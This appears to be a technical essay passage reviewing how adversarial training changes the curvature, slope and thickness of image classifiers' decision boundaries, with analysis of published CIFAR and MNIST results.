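Adversarial training cut the initial slope by a factor of about ten. It also raised the standard risk from 4.75 to 9.17 per cent. According to the first-order estimates, the adversarially trained network has the lower adversarial risk once ε exceeds 0.011, about 1/45 of its training radius.

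Both slopes are rough estimates. The 0.5 in the first row is based on five images, give or take two. Both slopes are probably too low because the sample excludes misclassified images, and an image close to one network's boundary is more likely to be misclassified by the other.

A low slope at zero doesn't guarantee low risk at larger radii. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* shows that for any two separate sets of radii, there are data and two classifiers such that one classifier is better on the first set and the other on the second. The risk curves of real classifiers also cross. When Scionis and colleagues moved away from a standard benchmark's radius, 17 CIFAR-10 defences changed rank by at least five places under Euclidean attacks.

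### Defining the curvature of a network's boundary

Let F be the logit of one class minus the logit of another. The boundary between the two classes lies where F = 0 (and no third logit is higher). At each boundary point, the shape operator is the linear map that describes how the unit normal turns as one moves along the boundary. Its eigenvalues are the principal curvatures. In a direction v of length one along the boundary, the curvature is, up to sign,

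vᵀ(∇²F)v / ‖∇F‖,

where ∇²F is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Multiplying F by a constant leaves this ratio unchanged.

Many studies instead report the Hessian of the loss, which can be large near a flat boundary, and they evaluate it at the images.

In networks with ReLU activations, ∇²F is zero almost everywhere because the gradient changes only at kinks. Paiton and colleagues therefore trained networks with a smooth activation. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues kept the ReLUs and compared gradients at points a short distance apart.

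Paiton and colleagues also argue that earlier formulas for boundary curvature are wrong, based on a test with spheres of known radius. The evidence against one of these formulas, which Poole and colleagues used in 2016, is weaker than it looks. Its reported average error is 5.0 for a circle of radius 0.1 and 1.0 for a sphere of the same radius in ten dimensions. Both errors equal the true curvature, 10, divided by the number of dimensions, which is exactly the error that would result if the formula gave every real curvature correctly and added one zero for the direction across the boundary. A related formula does not scale the gradient to length one, and its errors are smaller at radius 0.1 but far larger at radii 1 and 10. Older measurements are therefore usable if the code included this scaling, even where the printed formula did not.

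### Evidence that adversarial training flattens boundaries

In *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017) measured the principal curvatures of the decision boundaries of two small convolutional networks, at the boundary points nearest to 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. Most were close to zero. A few were large, both positive and negative, with a bias towards negative values.

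The strongly curved directions were similar from one image to another. Fawzi and colleagues collected 200 of them from 100 training images and projected adversarial perturbations onto the space they span. The projections kept 64 per cent of the perturbations' length in one network and 60 per cent in the other, compared with 25 per cent for random noise. Random noise within that space also changed far more labels than noise outside it. At any one boundary point, the curved directions are tangent to the boundary and the shortest attack is perpendicular to it. The overlap therefore suggests that some images are vulnerable in the directions in which the boundary curves near other images.

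After adversarial fine-tuning, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues saw flatter decision boundaries in two-dimensional cross-sections of ResNet-18 networks. They measured the curvature of the loss, rather than of the boundaries, at 100 test images, and it fell sharply. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a 20-step attack of four grey levels rose from 0.2 to 56.9 per cent.

One of the paper's measurements limits what can be inferred about the boundary from the loss. The cosine between the gradient and the direction in which the loss bends most was 0.43 before fine-tuning and 0.90 afterwards. The gradient points roughly across the boundary, so the largest curvature of the fine-tuned loss mostly measures how the score changes on the way to the boundary. The paper's evidence for a flatter boundary is therefore its cross-sections.

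In the 2026 study, Paiton and colleagues looked for the nearest boundary point to each image, then the nearest one in a direction perpendicular to the first, then in a direction perpendicular to both, and so on up to 50 directions. They computed the boundary's curvature for 50 of the 100 images, using the first ten directions. They also measured curvature at boundary points between pairs of test images.

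The adversarially trained network had flatter boundaries in both places. In both networks, every boundary point had both positive and negative principal curvatures. The boundary bent more within the space of adversarial directions than within randomly chosen spaces, and the difference between the two networks was smaller in the random spaces. The curvature values appear mainly in plots, so the reduction is hard to state as a single number.

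Training method affected the results more than architecture did. A much larger network, WideResNet-70-16, gave largely the same results, though the curvature comparison covered only ten images. Networks trained on MNIST also gave broadly consistent results, and their distances to the boundary varied less across five training seeds than across images.

Even the flatter boundary of the adversarially trained network is not flat. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so an image's decision region can border those of at most nine other classes. If the boundary with each class were a single flat surface, a search that takes the nearest boundary point at every step could find at most nine mutually perpendicular directions. Each direction it picks would be a combination of the nine surfaces' normals, and any direction perpendicular to all nine normals runs parallel to the boundary. A slightly inexact search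 could find more than nine, but the later boundary points would then be much farther away. In both networks, the search found 50 directions for each of the 100 images, and the distances grew slowly. The limits on pixel values complicate this argument a little, but it is hard to explain so many directions unless the boundary bends or has many separate pieces.

Fawzi and colleagues (2017) and Paiton and colleagues (2026) both report a bias towards negative curvature near ordinary images, but they may not be describing the same shape. A boundary that closes around the image has positive curvature in the 2026 paper but negative curvature if the 2017 formula is taken literally.

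### Low curvature with little gain in robustness

If flatness caused robustness, a network with low curvature should be robust however it was trained. Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022) built networks to test this in *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*. They used an activation function whose curvature can be reduced during training, and limited how much each layer can stretch its input. Their measure, normalised curvature, is the largest curvature of the loss at an image divided by the length of the loss gradient there, so scaling the loss does not change it.

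The table shows their results for ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. The slopes in the last column come from fitting aε + bε² to the accuracies at ε = 0, 0.05 and 0.1.

| Training method | Gradient length | Normalised curvature | Accuracy at ε = 0.1 | Slope at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.7 | 271 | 37.6% | 3.0 |
| Low-curvature network | 22.0 | 70 | 39.7% | 2.7 |
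| Smooth activation and weight decay | 18.1 | 70 | 38.0% | 2.7 |
| Gradient penalty | 8.9 | 89 | 61.1% | 0.5 |
| Curvature regularisation | 8.9 | 116 | 61.3% | 0.5 |
| Low-curvature network with gradient penalty | 9.9 | 25 | 63.4% | 0.5 |
| Adversarial training | 8.0 | 64 | 64.7% | 0.5 |

The low-curvature network has about a quarter of the ordinary network's normalised curvature, but only two points more accuracy at ε = 0.1. The four robust networks have similar gradient lengths and almost the same slope, although their curvatures range from 25 to 116. In these data, the slope varies with the gradient length and hardly depends on the curvature. That fits a first-order term without curvature, although Srinivas and colleagues measured the loss at the images and not the boundary.

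Curvature makes some difference at a given gradient length. Adding the low-curvature design to a gradient penalty raised accuracy from 61.1 to 63.4 per cent at ε = 0.1, and from 38.1 to 42.7 per cent at ε = 0.2. The gain was larger at the larger ε, as one would expect from an effect of second order in ε.

These results weaken the argument that low curvature is the main cause of robustness. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had supported that argument by penalising the curvature of the loss. Under attack at eight grey levels, their ResNet-18 reached 36.3 per cent accuracy, compared with 43.7 per cent for adversarial training and zero for ordinary training. But in the table, curvature regularisation also more than halves the gradient length and does no better than a plain gradient penalty, so its benefit may come from the smaller gradients.

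The theoretical bound from the same 2018 work also contains both quantities. Suppose the loss at an input is c below the level at which the label changes, its gradient has length G, and its largest curvature is ν. If the loss is quadratic, the distance to the boundary is at least

(G/ν)·(√(1 + 2νc/G²) − 1).

With c = G = 1, the bound falls from 1 to 0.5 as ν rises from 0 to 4. Doubling the gradient while the curvature stays at zero also halves the bound.

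Yang, Khanna and colleagues (2020), in *Boundary thickness and robustness in learning models*, proposed a different geometric measure called boundary thickness. They draw a line from an image to an adversarial example, measure how much of its length lies where the network is undecided, and average over images. In most of their experiments, the network counts as undecided where the original class leads the other by between 0 and 0.75 in probability.

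On CIFAR-10, networks trained on blends of pairs of images had thicker boundaries than networks trained with standard weight decay, which had thicker boundaries than networks trained without it. Robustness to noise, blur and similar corruptions followed the same order. Adversarially trained networks with thicker boundaries tended to have a smaller drop in robust accuracy from training to test images. The margin, which is the smallest distance to the boundary in the data set, did not distinguish these networks. This is unsurprising because the margin depends on one input, and the smallest of 10,000 distances is typically only about 0.00005 when the slope is 2.

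Thickness can't replace the first-order term, however, because it depends on the score as well as the boundary. For a linear classifier with weights w, the zone from 0 to 0.75 is 1.95/‖w‖ wide. Doubling all the weights and the offset halves the thickness but leaves every prediction and the adversarial risk unchanged. The observed link between thickness and robustness must therefore come from how training shapes both together.

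### Are the usual training radii small?

A radius is small in the sense of the expansion if the first-order term accounts for most of the extra risk. The radius used to train the adversarially trained CIFAR-100 network in the table, ε = 0.1, is not small in this sense, because the fitted slope accounts for only 4.5 of the 12.3 percentage points of extra risk. The extra risk at 0.1 is almost three times the extra risk at 0.05, whereas linear growth would only double it. A boundary in a relatively sparse region can produce this upward bend, as with the two Gaussians, but so can an attack that works less well at small radii.

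For the CIFAR-10 network trained at ε = 0.5, adversarial risk seems closer to linear in the radius. Extending the initial slope to 0.5 gives 23 points of extra risk, and the measured value is 25. However, the slope at zero could be much smaller, because the first range contains only five images. For the ordinary network, 0.5 is far too large for a linear estimate, since the adversary succeeds on all 100 images at smaller radii.

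Results are similar for attacks limited by the largest pixel change. With changes of up to eight grey levels per pixel, the accuracy of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' adversarially trained ResNet-18 fell from 79.4 to 43.7 per cent, so the adversary could overturn almost half of its correct predictions. *Not So Robust After All* (2023) reports that for a ResNet-18 trained against this kind of attack, the average distance to the boundary was less than the training radius. At such radii, adversarial training still penalises the nonlocal perimeter, but that perimeter can be far from its limit, the weighted boundary measure.

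Linearised losses and gradient penalties reach their limits at even smaller radii. Szymkowiak and colleagues measured how far an image can move before the response of an image encoder, the part of a network that turns an image into features, differs by 10 per cent from its linear prediction. In random directions, the median distance was between 0.05 and 0.31 grey levels for seven encoders, where one grey level is an average (root-mean-square) change of one brightness step per pixel. With adversarial training at Euclidean radii from 0.03 to 5, the median stayed between 0.20 and 0.23 grey levels, or roughly 0.3 to 0.35 in Euclidean length at that image size. Over the same range of radii, the mean squared linear response shrank by a factor of about 1,700.

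This appears to contradict the finding that adversarial training makes the loss more linear. Part of the difference is scale, because a smaller gradient tends to come with a smaller Hessian. In the CIFAR-100 experiments, adversarial training reduced the Hessian of the loss twelvefold but normalised curvature only fourfold. The rest of the difference may arise because some measurements are of losses and others of features, and some use the most curved direction while others use random ones.

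A short linear range doesn't imply a curved boundary, because a network's output can be strongly nonlinear across a flat boundary. The encoder results are therefore evidence against using gradients to predict what happens at ordinary radii, but they don't test the geometric expansion.

### Boundary size and other explanations for flatness

None of these studies integrates the data density over a network's boundary. The slope of a risk curve estimates that integral indirectly, and the tenfold drop on CIFAR-10 is the best evidence that adversarial training can lower it. But nobody has compared such a slope with an independent estimate, for example one based on random noise. A low slope also doesn't show whether the boundary became smaller or moved to where the data are sparser.

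Lunk and colleagues take a different approach that comes close to measuring the decision boundary. The coarea formula links their gradient penalty to boundary size averaged over all thresholds, but their experiments measured the gradients of a network's outputs and did not isolate the boundary at the threshold that decides the label.

The flatter boundaries partly fit the theory, because the best boundary at a positive radius smooths out short ripples in the Bayes boundary. But a smaller first-order term doesn't by itself require low curvature, as the example of the short wave with sharp crests showed, so other causes of the flatness are worth considering.

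Part of the drop in curvature after adversarial training may come from where the curvature is measured. At the boundary point nearest to an image, a boundary that bends around the image can't have a curvature greater than 1 divided by the distance, or another part of it would be closer. The median distance in the CIFAR-10 comparison was about 0.11 for the ordinary network and about 0.84 for the adversarially trained one, which puts the limits near 9 and 1.2. The largest possible positive curvature therefore fell by a factor of almost eight just because the boundary moved away. This can't be the whole explanation, because the boundary also became flatter between pairs of test images, where the limit doesn't apply. Multiplying each curvature by the distance to the image would make the comparison fairer.

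Tilt could explain the lower slope without any change in curvature or boundary size along the data. Yang and colleagues discuss the idea that ordinary networks place their boundaries at a shallow angle to the surface the data lie on. In the earlier example of data on a line, such a tilt made the slope ten times as large without changing the standard risk. For linear classifiers on separable data, Yang and colleagues prove that a thicker boundary limits how far the boundary can tilt away from the maximum-margin boundary. Testing this explanation on images would require measuring the angle between the boundary and the directions in which natural images vary, which can't be determined from distances and principal curvatures alone.
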